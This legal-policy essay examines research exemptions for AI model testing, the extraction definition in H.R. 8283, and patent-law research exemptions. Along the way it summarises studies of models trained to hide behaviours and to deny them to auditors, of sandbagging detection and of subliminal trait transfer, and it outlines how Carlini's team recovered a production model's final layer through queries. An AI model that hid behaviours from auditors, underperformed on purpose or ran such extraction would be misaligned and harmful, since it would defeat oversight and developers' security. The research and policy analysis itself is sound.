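A usable research exemption has to list the acts it covers, from sending a query to keeping a copy of a model that its developer has withdrawn. A single project can involve several acts that fall under different rules, so a law that just permitted "research" would leave researchers unsure which acts were allowed.

### Acts that need only an account

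Querying a model by hand breaks few rules. The main exception is red teaming, or adversarial testing, because a successful test may bypass safety measures, which terms of use like OpenAI's forbid. A new ban on extraction could also cover ordinary queries if it defined extraction by the number or pattern of queries.

Most serious testing needs automation, which the general terms of OpenAI and Midjourney both restrict. If Project A's team typed one query a minute for eight hours a day, its 20,000 queries would take 42 working days. Some studies are much larger. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues had an AI agent investigate 56 models with 13 sets of tools, repeating each combination 16 times, for a total of 11,648 investigations, each with its own series of queries. An exemption that covered only manual queries would be nearly useless to Project A.

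An exemption also has to cover storing and publishing the outputs. Terms of service can restrict what customers do with outputs, and a large stored collection might count as stolen property under a broad trade secret claim or extraction ban. Researchers need the collection so that others can check their results. Outputs can also contain other people's work, such as the near-copies of film frames that Southen got from Midjourney. An exemption from the developer's rights would not affect the studios' copyright in those images.

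### What each level of access allows

An account usually gives only black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish it from four other kinds:

| Access | What researchers get | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Run standard tests, search for inputs that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Search for failures more efficiently |
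| De facto white-box | Any analysis they like on the developer's servers, but no copy of the weights | Study activations, fine-tune the model, run stronger adversarial tests |
| White-box | The weights themselves | All of the above, and copy the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Trace faults to their causes, choose tests the developer has not run |

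Their main argument for deeper access is that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Queries can prove that a fault exists, but a clean result may only mean that the testers tried the wrong inputs. Suppose an auditor suspects a model of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and wants to know whether it treats conservatives and liberals differently. Black-box access only lets the auditor compare conversations, while white-box access also lets them check whether the model's activations reveal the user's politics. If they don't, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

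*AuditBench*, however, provides some evidence that black-box tools can work better than white-box ones. Each of its models had a hidden behavior, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests, and was given extra training not to admit it. The agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat. The best tool, which had a second AI model write varied prompts, raised this to 58%. The three best tools were all black-box. On the models with the strongest training against confession, white-box tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

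White-box access may still be necessary to find some faults. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often failed to use the evidence its tools produced, so a better investigator might learn more from the same tools. They mention an earlier exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. They also needed weights to build the benchmark, because they trained the hidden behaviors into copies of openly released models, mainly Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They then published the altered models. Even research that favors black-box tools can therefore require copying, modifying and sharing weights.

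Every exemption should cover black-box testing, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the minimum for an informative audit because it shows how a system behaves in practice. For deeper access, listing the permitted acts is safer than permitting "white-box research", because experts define the access levels differently. Casper and colleagues do not count fine-tuning as grey-box access, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-wrote, counts fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box.

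The acts also fall under different rules. The terms of service govern fine-tuning through a developer's own service, since the weights never leave the developer. Fine-tuning a downloaded model modifies the weights, which the license or a new exclusive right could forbid. To read activations, researchers have to run the model, which loads a copy of the weights into the computer's memory. A clause that permitted analysis but not copying could therefore prevent Project B from starting.

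### Safety research that trains on outputs

Developers particularly want to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs, but researchers can answer some safety questions only by doing this kind of training. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student began to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

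The team could not reliably detect the trait in the training data, either by hand or with AI classifiers. Project C therefore has to train a model, because its team could read all 50,000 outputs and still not know which traits they would pass on. The version published in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports the same effect when the teacher writes code or mathematical reasoning. It suggests that safety evaluations may need to examine where a model's training data came from as well as how the model behaves.

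Later work makes the effect look fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model instead. It also depended on the instructions placed before each question. One student model, whose teacher model favored wolves, named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones used in training. Without instructions, it named them in 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% for an untrained model.

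Nief and colleagues also had to train on outputs to correct the original finding. They used 10,000 examples per dataset and usually six datasets, so a single trait could take 60,000 outputs, more than all of Project C. They focused on open models because OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning service.

Project C may need more permissions than it first appears to. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with caveats, that some attitudes, such as a liking for New York City, can also pass between model families through normal-looking text. To study the original effect in a closed model, the team would probably have to train the student through the developer's fine-tuning service. If it trains a small open model instead, it also copies and modifies that model's weights. It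 could then need exemptions from two developers' rights, one covering the outputs and the other covering the small model.

### Security research that looks like extraction

A close precedent for Project D is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), in which Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer of two OpenAI models by querying them. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *h* numbers by a matrix **W** to produce a score for every word fragment it could write next. There are tens of thousands of these scores, but they all depend on the same *h* numbers. Once researchers have collected *h* independent lists of scores, every further list is a combination of earlier ones. They can therefore find *h*, the model's width, by counting the independent lists, and the width often indicates the model's overall size. Researchers can also work out **W** from these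 lists, except for an unknown *h* × *h* transformation.

The team recovered the whole matrix for two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. Each extraction took at most tens of millions of queries. They also found the width of two versions of GPT-3.5, for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it. A single layer is far from a working copy, and they saw no obvious way to extend the method to the rest of the model.

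A rule based only on technique would class this as extraction, because the team sent an enormous number of queries to recover secret parameters. But unlike a thief, the team obtained OpenAI's approval beforehand, checked the results with the company, deleted the data and agreed not to publish the width of GPT-3.5. They also warned other services they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

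Carlini and colleagues attacked only OpenAI's production models because they could not get advance approval to attack any others. Another group discovered the same weakness independently, so attackers could probably have found it too. An exemption could let researchers test models whose developers refuse permission. But an exemption that excluded competitors' employees would have excluded most of this team, since nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind.

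Some projects produce a substitute for the product they study. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes how researchers imitated commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. They trained their own model on those models' outputs for under $300. If Project D used this method, it would also need permission to train on outputs, and there would be a stronger case for limiting what its team may do with the resulting model.

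### Repeating an experiment after the model changes

Replication adds two acts to the list: sharing a model with another team, and keeping it available after its developer retires it. Developers often change hosted models, sometimes without notice. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of whether models could recognize prime numbers, in which scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Researchers can no longer use either of those versions of GPT-3.5.

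*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers on language models in software engineering. Only 18 used OpenAI's models and supplied code or data. Five of those were complete enough to rerun, and none of the five fully reproduced its original results. An exemption would not have helped with the other 13, because their published materials were unusable.

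Open models can become unavailable too. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight of them through a commercial hosting service, and four were gone within ten weeks. Someone with the weights and enough computing power could still run those models, but could not repeat the study exactly as specified. Repeated runs of identical requests also did not fully agree in 72% of the combinations of model and prompt.

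A replicator therefore needs several things:

- the exact version of the model, or a copy of its weights
- the code, settings, and details of the hardware and software
- the dates of the tests
- the raw outputs, to tell a real difference from ordinary variation

The team that ran the original study can store a copy of an open model and pass it on if the license allows. A new exclusive right in the weights could prevent this, especially if the developer has withdrawn the model or the team has modified it. An exemption could let the team share the weights with researchers replicating the study without letting it publish them to everyone.

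Only the developer can keep an old version of a closed model running, so researchers trying to replicate a study on that version would need a law requiring the developer to provide access, not an exemption. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no developer that guaranteed lasting access to exact model versions.

Replication can also conflict with security. Outsiders can't repeat the original attack on OpenAI's models because Carlini's team deleted its data and OpenAI changed its interface. But the team also tried its method on six open models, where anyone can check the results, and found the width of five of them exactly or to within one.

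### How far open models can stand in for closed ones

If open models could always replace closed ones, an exemption would need to cover only work on downloaded weights. Open models are usually better for studying how language models behave in general, because researchers can keep using the same version and study it without hidden instructions or filters. According to Michaelov and colleagues, a closed model is sufficient without further safeguards only for showing that something is possible or generating solutions that people can check. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that every study of a closed model include at least one open model for comparison.

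Open models can also reveal weaknesses in closed ones. Casper and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working on an open model first. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best open models are only 6 to 12 months behind closed ones, and says that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier.

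But testing an open model can't show whether a particular closed product is safe. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it had become excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. Tests of a different model would not have found those faults. The lag of 6 to 12 months between closed and open models also matters for dangerous abilities, because closed models may have been in use for much of a year before an open model can do the same things.

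Open models can serve as substitutes only while researchers are free to use them. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* warns that limits on publishing weights could slow research on interpretability, safety and security, with the effect depending on how broad the limits are. A new exclusive right could similarly slow research on models that are already public.

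### The acts each project needs

The table assumes that Project B uses an open model and that Project C trains a small open model on a closed model's outputs. The last row shows who would have to keep the original model available.

| Act | What could forbid it | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying a hosted model | Terms on bypassing safeguards; a new extraction ban | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
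| Automated querying | Terms on automation; trade secret law | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Storing and publishing outputs | Terms on outputs; a new extraction ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training on outputs | Terms on competing models; a new extraction ban | No | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | Terms of service | No | No | Only to study a closed student | No |
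| Reading activations | License; a new exclusive right | No | Yes | No | No |
| Copying weights | License; trade secret law if the weights are secret; a new exclusive right | No | Yes | Small model | Perhaps one layer |
| Modifying weights | License; a new exclusive right | No | Perhaps | Small model | No |
| Sharing weights with a replicator | License; a new exclusive right | No | Yes | Small model | No |
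| Keeping a retired model available | License or a new exclusive right for open models; the developer's choice for closed ones | Developer | Research team | Developer | Developer |

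## Reading the research clauses in current bills against model theft

The main American bill against model theft has no research exemption. H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), would have the government identify foreigners who extract the capabilities of American models, publish their names and, in some cases, sanction them. Whether a research project counts as extraction depends largely on the model owner's terms of service.

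Developers could not sue anyone under the bill. It matters to researchers because it contains a full legal definition of model extraction, which lawmakers could copy into later laws.

### What counts as an extraction attack

The bill protects only "closed-source" models with an American owner. The owner must keep the weights private, set the terms of access, and offer the model only through an interface the owner controls.

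An attack on such a model is the unauthorized extraction of its capabilities "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also do at least one of the following:

- get around technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials
- break terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to replicate, develop, train or improve another model

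The purpose requirement gives researchers most of their protection, because someone who only wants to know how a model behaves is not building another one. But the new model does not have to compete with the original, so researchers lose this protection even if they are building a small model that never leaves a university laboratory.

Officials could infer the purpose from the circumstances. The bill lists the volume, structure and timing of the queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and whether the queries match another model's development schedule. Project A would show several of these signs. The list has no factors that favor a researcher, such as a published research plan or advance notice to the developer, so officials could consider these but would not have to.

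The rule on terms of service applies only if the terms "specifically" prohibit using outputs for another model, so a general ban on automated queries would not be enough. OpenAI's terms for individual users prohibit this only for competing models, so a team could argue that they permit training a small research model. However, the rule on access controls also covers "contractual" controls. If every breach of contract counted as getting around one, the word "specifically" would have no effect. That is a good reason to read "contractual" as covering only terms about who may use the service, but an agency might read it more broadly.

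The definition also describes extraction as happening through queries. The bill therefore may not cover direct theft of the weights, such as an employee smuggling out the file, though trade secret law already does.

### The owner's control over the exclusion

The bill excludes training from the definition if it complies with the owner's terms, has the owner's express authorization, or falls "within a permitted exception". The bill does not define "permitted exception". The phrase could refer to an exception in law, such as fair use, which allows some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works. But the words "of the owner" follow soon afterwards and may apply to this phrase too. If they do, the exception would be one that the owner permits, and the exclusion would depend entirely on the owner.

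Even the more generous reading may not help much, because fair use is a defense to copyright infringement and a model's outputs are mostly not copyrighted. A team that breaks the terms by training on those outputs would need another exception, and the bill contains none.

The owner can also change its terms. If a developer that now forbids using its outputs only to train competing models began to forbid all training on them, Project C could become an extraction attack without any action by Congress. A developer could also protect all academic training by adding a sentence to its terms.

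The exclusion is also limited to "model training activities", and Project D might recover parameters without training anything. If it did, and the owner had approved, the team would have to rely on the word "unauthorized" in the main definition, which should lead to the same result.

The bill mentions research only in its opening "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that gives researchers no enforceable protection. That passage calls authorized training "a legitimate research method", but the authorization again comes from the owner. The bill has one exception that does not depend on the owner. A service that helps people in countries such as China get online to express themselves freely would not count as a provider of fraudulent accounts just because it does so. An exception for safety testing could take the same form.

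### The four projects under the bill

Project A should fall outside the definition. Its tests may get around access controls, but they are not meant to build another model. The risk of falling within the definition is greater if the laboratory also develops models, because its queries might coincide with its training schedule. The project could also fall within the definition if the team used the results to train a filter that detects dangerous answers, because the filter would be "another AI model" even though its purpose was safety.

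Project B is outside the definition if it uses an openly released model. For a closed model, the team would need the developer's cooperation, which would also count as authorization. But the bill describes closed models as those whose weights are "not willingly shared with third parties". Read literally, that wording might remove the bill's protection from a developer that gave its weights to an outside auditor. The drafters probably did not intend this, because another part of the definition allows hosting that the owner has specifically authorized. A cautious developer could still cite that wording as a reason to refuse Project B.

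Project C faces the most legal risk because it trains another model. The team could argue that a trait such as a love of owls is not a capability, but the bill does not define "capabilities", and its opening passage gives "other technical characteristics" as an example. Project C probably meets the definition if the owner's terms prohibit all training on outputs, but the team has a reasonable defense if the terms prohibit only training competing models.

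The result for Project D depends on its method. Carlini's team trained no substitute model and had OpenAI's approval. Without approval, the outcome would be uncertain. The bill refers to replicating "another" model, whereas someone who copies a model replicates that same model. Officials would probably ignore this wording problem, but the team could still argue that it wanted to measure a leak, not to replicate anything. That argument would be much weaker if Project D trained an imitation.

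### Foreign and American researchers

The government could list only an "entity of concern", which must be foreign. An entity qualifies if it is in a country of concern, has a parent company there, or acts under the direction of an organization based there. The countries of concern are China, Russia, and any others that the government designates from an existing export-control list. A foreign person in any country also qualifies by conducting or attempting an extraction attack on an American model.

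A university team in Toronto that ran Project C in breach of the terms could therefore become an entity of concern, but a team in Boston that did the same thing could not. A finding that the Toronto team had carried out an attack would establish both that it was an entity of concern and that it had broken one of the bill's rules. A team in Beijing would already be an entity of concern because of its location, but officials would still have to find that it had broken one of the rules before they could list or sanction it.

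The bill is less clear about who counts as foreign inside a university. It defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a "United States person", but does not define that term. A foreign doctoral student in Boston could not tell from the text alone whether the bill applied to her.

Researchers in countries of concern face a further risk, even if they have no plan to train a model. The bill also targets foreign entities that knowingly give others accounts to get around a developer's location restrictions. This might cover a Hong Kong laboratory that shared an account with colleagues in Beijing so they could help with Project A, even if the whole team only ran safety tests.

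### What happens to a listed researcher

Officials would have 180 days after the bill became law to complete their first assessment. They would then have to put the people and organizations they identified as attackers on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" for up to five years. A committee of agencies would vote on adding organizations to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The president could also block their assets. The sanctions have exceptions for food, medicine, humanitarian aid and intelligence work, but not for research.

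The bill provides no hearing before publication and no procedure for getting off the attackers list. Officials would need a developer's permission to publish its confidential information on the list, so a researcher might never see the evidence against her.

Just Security favors making the asset blocks optional, because the president could use the threat of them to bargain with Chinese companies. The president could also use that discretion to spare an academic. But any attacker that officials identify must be named publicly, and a university laboratory with no American assets might be hurt more by the publicity than by a sanction. If the president blocked a laboratory's assets, its American collaborators could face penalties for dealing with it.

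The list is unlikely to include many academics. In its cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office predicts that very few additional people and organizations would face penalties and that the agencies would need the equivalent of five more full-time employees. The estimate does not cover researchers who would drop a project to avoid the risk.

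### The bill's progress in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 after a meeting on April 22, 2026, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the AI policy institute IAPS. The committee adopted a technical amendment by the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, that moved the State Department's duties to the Commerce Department. In June, Huizenga proposed adding the bill to the annual defense bill. His text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), includes the change of department but keeps the original exclusion and definition of an attack. The committee's work therefore seems to have left researchers' position unchanged.

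The House passed the defense bill on July 22 (Bullis, 2026, *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war*), but that vote alone does not show whether the bill included Huizenga's text. This may be why accounts differ on whether the House has passed the model-theft bill. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the federal government to pass it, which suggests that it was not yet law. As of early December, it is safest to treat H.R. 8283 as a committee-approved proposal that Congress could still amend.

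### Four amendments and the supporters' reply

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, supports the bill but wants four changes. They appear in an article by Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*:

1. Define an attack as intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction, instead of relying on terms of service.
2. Publish a summary of the evidence for each name on the attackers list, while protecting classified sources.
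3. Add safe harbors for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing.
4. Explain how the government's own AI development complies with the standards in the bill.

The first and third changes would help the four projects most. The table assumes that a foreign team runs each project, because officials could not list an American team.

| Project | Bill as written | With a definition based on account fraud | With a research safe harbor |
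|---|---|---|---|
| A | Outside, unless officials infer another purpose | Outside | Outside |
| B, on an open model | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| C | Probably inside if the terms forbid its training | Outside if the account is genuine | Outside if the team qualifies |
| D | Unclear, but probably inside if it trains an imitation in breach of the terms | Outside if the account is genuine | Outside if the team qualifies |

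The new definition would protect more people than the safe harbor, because a researcher with a genuine account would not have to prove that she is an academic or that her work is legitimate. The safe harbor would still help a team that used a false name to keep the developer from recognizing its tests and treating them differently. Maldonado does not propose wording for the safe harbor, so Congress would have to decide who qualifies.

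A narrower definition that left out terms-of-service violations might also fail to cover some commercial campaigns. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) reports that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. Some of that conduct might break a model developer's terms without involving fraud. Congress could keep terms of service in the definition for large commercial campaigns and exempt research separately, but then the safe harbor would have to be much more precise.

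Supporters of the bill think it already protects legitimate research. FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an endorsement by a group that lobbies on national security, points out that the bill distinguishes distillation with the owner's approval from extraction attacks. The bill does make this distinction, which protects researchers whom a developer is happy to help. But it does not address research the developer would rather prevent, such as the extraction tests that only OpenAI approved for Carlini's team.

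Critics can also overstate the danger. Before proposing the amendments, Maldonado warned in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* that laws against distillation could accidentally criminalize ordinary academic benchmarking, the comparison of models on standard tests. But H.R. 8283 does not make extraction itself a crime, and its criminal penalties are for people who violate the sanctions. Benchmarking alone also lacks the purpose the definition requires. The harder case is a foreign laboratory that compares its own model with an American one to find weaknesses to fix, since it intends to improve another model.

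Some proposed amendments could make matters worse for researchers. IAPS wants Congress to treat everyone identified in the assessments as having engaged in activity connected to significant trade secret theft, which could lead to further sanctions. If the current definition stayed in place, this could apply to a foreign academic who had only broken terms of service. IAPS also suggests banning federal agencies from using models made by entities of concern, with an exemption for national security and research. That exemption would let agencies study Chinese models, but it would not protect independent researchers who study American ones.

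### Other bills and other countries

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Senator Adam Schiff and three other members of Congress introduced in July 2026, addresses a different legal problem. Companies that share information about attacks may worry about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. According to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, the bill would let "non-Federal entities" share information in good faith if their only purpose was to prevent, investigate or reduce an AI security risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the release of a dangerous model, after giving written notice.

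"Non-Federal entities" appears broad enough to include universities, and Schiff's office says the bill would help security researchers as well as AI companies. Project A's team could use it to warn several developers about a flaw that their models share. But antitrust law rarely stops academics from testing models, and an antitrust exemption would not excuse a breach of terms or require a developer to reopen a closed account. Easier sharing could even harm some researchers. If one developer mistook Project A for distillation and shared the account details, other developers might block the team too.

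The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill from October 2026, would give researchers another chance to influence the definition. Johnson reports that it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the normal sharing of open models. NIST could consult researchers and revise its definition more easily than Congress could amend a statute. The standards would be voluntary, so a bad definition would not lead directly to sanctions, but it could still encourage developers to block any account that sends thousands of similar queries.

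This bill also covers fewer foreigners. Its entities of concern are people and organizations based in Russia, China, Iran or North Korea, or acting under the direction of companies based there. The director of NIST could designate others, but running Project C would not automatically make a team in Toronto an entity of concern.

H.R. 8283 could also influence the law in other countries, because it requires a diplomatic strategy for working with allies against extraction. Maldonado wants common norms with countries including the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and France. Those governments would have good reason to ask for a research exemption first, since the current text could put their academics, but not American ones, on a public list.

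## What patent law's research and regulatory-testing exemptions offer

Patent law has two exemptions that Congress or another legislature could borrow. Experimental use lets people study an invention without its owner's permission, and a regulatory-testing exemption lets them use an invention to produce data for a government agency. Neither would apply to a new right in model weights unless lawmakers wrote it in, so their value depends on how well their wording would suit that right. The European version of experimental use would suit Projects A, B and D, but the American version is so narrow that it excludes a university's ordinary research. A regulatory-testing exemption helps only if an agency wants the results.

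### How the American doctrine shrank

American judges created the experimental use exemption. In *Whittemore v. Cutter* (1813), Justice Joseph Story wrote that the legislature could not have meant to punish someone who built a patented machine "merely for philosophical experiments" or to find out whether it worked as described. "Philosophical" is an old word for "scientific", as FindLaw's *The Looming Crisis Over the Research Use Exception To Patent Infringement* points out. Story's wording would fit AI research well, since Project B is a scientific experiment and Project A checks whether a model's safeguards work.

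Later judges dropped the part of the exception that covered checking whether an invention works. By 1861 a federal court considered it settled that the exception covered experiments for philosophical taste, curiosity or amusement, and did not mention such checks. *Renting Space on the Shoulders of Giants* (Saunders, 2003) still gives them as a typical example of experimental use, but *Pitcairn v. United States* (1976) had already rejected the defense in a similar case. The government had tested the lifting ability of helicopters with patented rotors, and it lost because the helicopters also served its "legitimate business".

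The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, relied on that phrase to decide *Roche Products Inc. v. Bolar Pharmaceutical Co.* (1984). Bolar wanted to sell a generic version of Roche's sleeping pill Dalmane as soon as the patent expired. Approval could take more than two years, so Bolar obtained five kilograms of the active ingredient and prepared to start the required tests early. The trial judge thought this use was too small and too experimental to infringe. The Federal Circuit reversed because Bolar's reasons were purely commercial and the economic stakes were large, even if it used little of the drug. The judges called the exception "truly narrow" and left any new one to Congress.

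Bolar was a company preparing a product, so academics could still hope that the exception covered them. The Federal Circuit ended most of that hope in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002). John Madey, a physicist, had moved his laser laboratory from Stanford to Duke and personally owned two patents on its equipment. Duke removed him as laboratory director in 1997, he resigned the next year, and Duke kept using the equipment. When he sued, the trial judge accepted Duke's defense that it was a nonprofit university doing research.

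The appeals court held that nonprofit status did not determine whether the defense applied. It reasoned that a university's business is education and research, and that even a project with no commercial use furthers that business by teaching students, raising the university's status and attracting grants. Only work done "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry" could qualify. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to apply the narrower test, without finding Duke liable, and said Duke had to prove the defense.

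Almost everyone competent to test an AI model would fail to meet this standard, because professors, nonprofit evaluators and auditing firms do such work as part of their job. A hobbyist who jailbreaks models for fun would have a better claim. Surveys suggest that most academics kept working as they had before *Madey*, but a university's lawyers would find it harder to ignore a similar rule if a developer had written to complain.

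### The European rule

European law is more generous because judges look mainly at what an experiment is about and much less at who runs it. Article 27(b) of the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court, a treaty that covers most EU countries, protects "acts done for experimental purposes relating to the subject-matter of the patented invention". Another clause of the same article already protects private, noncommercial acts, so Article 27(b) would add much less if it covered only noncommercial experiments.

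Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached this result under very similar wording in its two *Clinical Trials* decisions. In the first, from 1995, a company had given patients a patented protein, interferon gamma, to learn whether it could treat further diseases. The court allowed the trials because they sought new knowledge about the invention itself, and it did not matter that the company hoped to profit. The second decision, from 1997, concerned the anemia drug erythropoietin. The court held that trials could qualify even if their purpose was to get a competing product approved.

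Under the 1997 decision, an experiment loses protection if it has no connection with the technical content of the invention, if it is larger than its purpose requires, or if its real aim is to disrupt the owner's sales. The limit on scale would work well for AI. Project A could justify 20,000 queries by showing how many it needed to detect rare failures, but a rival that collected millions of answers to coding questions would struggle to name an experiment that required so many. The limit on disruption is riskier because a developer could accuse a team that publishes proof of dangerous behavior of trying to drive away the developer's customers. A new law should therefore specify that harm from accurate findings does not count as disruption.

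Under the European rule, the government would have had a much better argument in *Pitcairn*, because measuring a rotor's lift is an experiment on the rotor. Duke might still have lost if its physicists were using Madey's laser to study other things, because they would have been using the invention as equipment.

### Research on a model and research with it

The scope of the European rule depends largely on that difference between research on a thing and research with it. A scientist who takes apart a patented microscope to see how well it focuses is doing research on it. A scientist who uses it to look at cells is doing research with it, and needs a license or a microscope from an authorized seller. The same technique can count as either kind of research, as variations on the four projects show.

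| Project | Research on the model | Research with the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | Testing whether it gives dangerous advice | Having it grade the answers of a different model |
| B | Learning how its activations represent a user's politics | Using its activations to sort medical records |
| C | Learning which of its traits a student model picks up | Training a student model to translate documents |
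| D | Measuring how much its interface reveals | Using what the interface reveals to design a new model |

Projects A, B and D, as described so far, are all in the middle column. But a drafter can't simply copy the phrase "subject-matter of the patented invention". A judge can compare an experiment with a patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define the invention, but model weights have no claims. If a law protected only research "relating to the weights", a developer could argue that Project A's team never saw the weights and was studying a commercial service. The exemption would also have to name the model's behavior, outputs and interface.

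Project C is the hard case because it both studies the large model and uses it to make another. The team wants to know which traits the large model passes on, and it finds out by training a new model on the large model's outputs, as a rival would. A judge who focused on the research question would probably exempt the project, but one who focused on the method might not.

Later research on this effect is even harder to classify. Nief and colleagues found that trait transfer depended on one method of fine-tuning, so they learned mainly about fine-tuning, and the teacher model was little more than a convenient source of data. The student model presents the opposite difficulty. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect only when the student and teacher shared a base model, so the student's origin is part of the subject of the research, even though the student looks like a laboratory tool.

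The simplest solution is an explicit provision that training on a model's outputs counts as research on that model if the purpose is to learn what such training transfers and nobody uses the resulting model for anything else. This would cover Cloud's and Nief's experiments but not the translation model in the table, even if a university built it for scholars.

A legislature could also exempt research with a model. Belgian patent law exempts scientific acts "on and/or with" an invention, and Swiss law entitles researchers who need a patented biotechnological tool to a nonexclusive license. The usual objection is that researchers are the main customers for a research tool, so an exemption would destroy its market. This objection is weaker for general-purpose AI models because most of their customers are not researchers. Researchers exempt from liability would also still have to pay for their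 accounts. But research with a model includes training other models on its outputs to improve them, which is the activity that developers most want to stop. An exemption that broad would need much stricter limits on who could use it and what they could do with the results.

### Testing for a regulator

Congress took up the *Roche* judges' invitation within months, adding section 271(e)(1) to the patent statute through its 1984 law on generic drugs. The section lets companies make and use a patented drug "solely" for purposes "reasonably related" to producing and submitting the data that federal drug law requires. Lawyers call this a Bolar exemption, after the company that lost *Roche*. Other countries have similar exemptions, and a World Trade Organization panel upheld Canada's in 2000. The American law was a compromise, since it also gave patent holders extra patent time to make up for delays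 in getting their drugs approved.

The US Supreme Court read "reasonably related" broadly in *Merck KGaA v. Integra Lifesciences I, Ltd* (2005). The case concerned work that the German company Merck had paid the Scripps Research Institute to do. Scripps was testing peptides, short chains of amino acids, to find one that could fight tumors by stopping new blood vessels from growing. Integra and a research institute held patents that covered the peptides, and a jury awarded them $15 million. The Federal Circuit agreed that the exemption did not apply, because Scripps had been looking for a promising drug and had not yet produced data for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

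The US Supreme Court rejected that reading because nobody knows in advance which candidate will succeed. It held that the exemption can cover laboratory and animal studies, experiments on drugs that a company later abandons, and results it never submits. Researchers need a reasonable basis for believing that the compound may work through a particular biological process to produce a particular effect. The research must also be appropriate to include in a submission if it succeeds. The Court did not decide whether every experiment at Scripps qualified for the exemption, and returned the case to the lower court.

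The justices did say that the exemption does not cover basic research on a compound if the scientists neither intend to develop a particular drug nor have good reason to expect the effect they are looking for. They left open whether it applies to research tools, but quoted a dissenting judge's remark that using a tool "is quite different from study of the tool itself". *Carving Out a Biotechnology Research Tool Exception to the Safe Harbor Provision* (Xiao, 2003) had already proposed excluding such tools.

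The facts of the case show how fine that distinction can be. Scripps apparently also compared new compounds with the patented peptides, using the peptides as positive controls (samples already known to work). The Court saw no research tools in the case, but a control is at least partly a tool. AI researchers similarly run established models to compare new ones with them.

The European Union has widened its own Bolar exemption. The old rule, in a 2001 directive, protects "the necessary studies and trials" for approval of generic drugs and biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines). Member states have applied it in different ways. According to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines, the replacement was published in the EU's Official Journal on December 3, 2026, and enters into force on December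 23. Most of its provisions will apply from December 2028.

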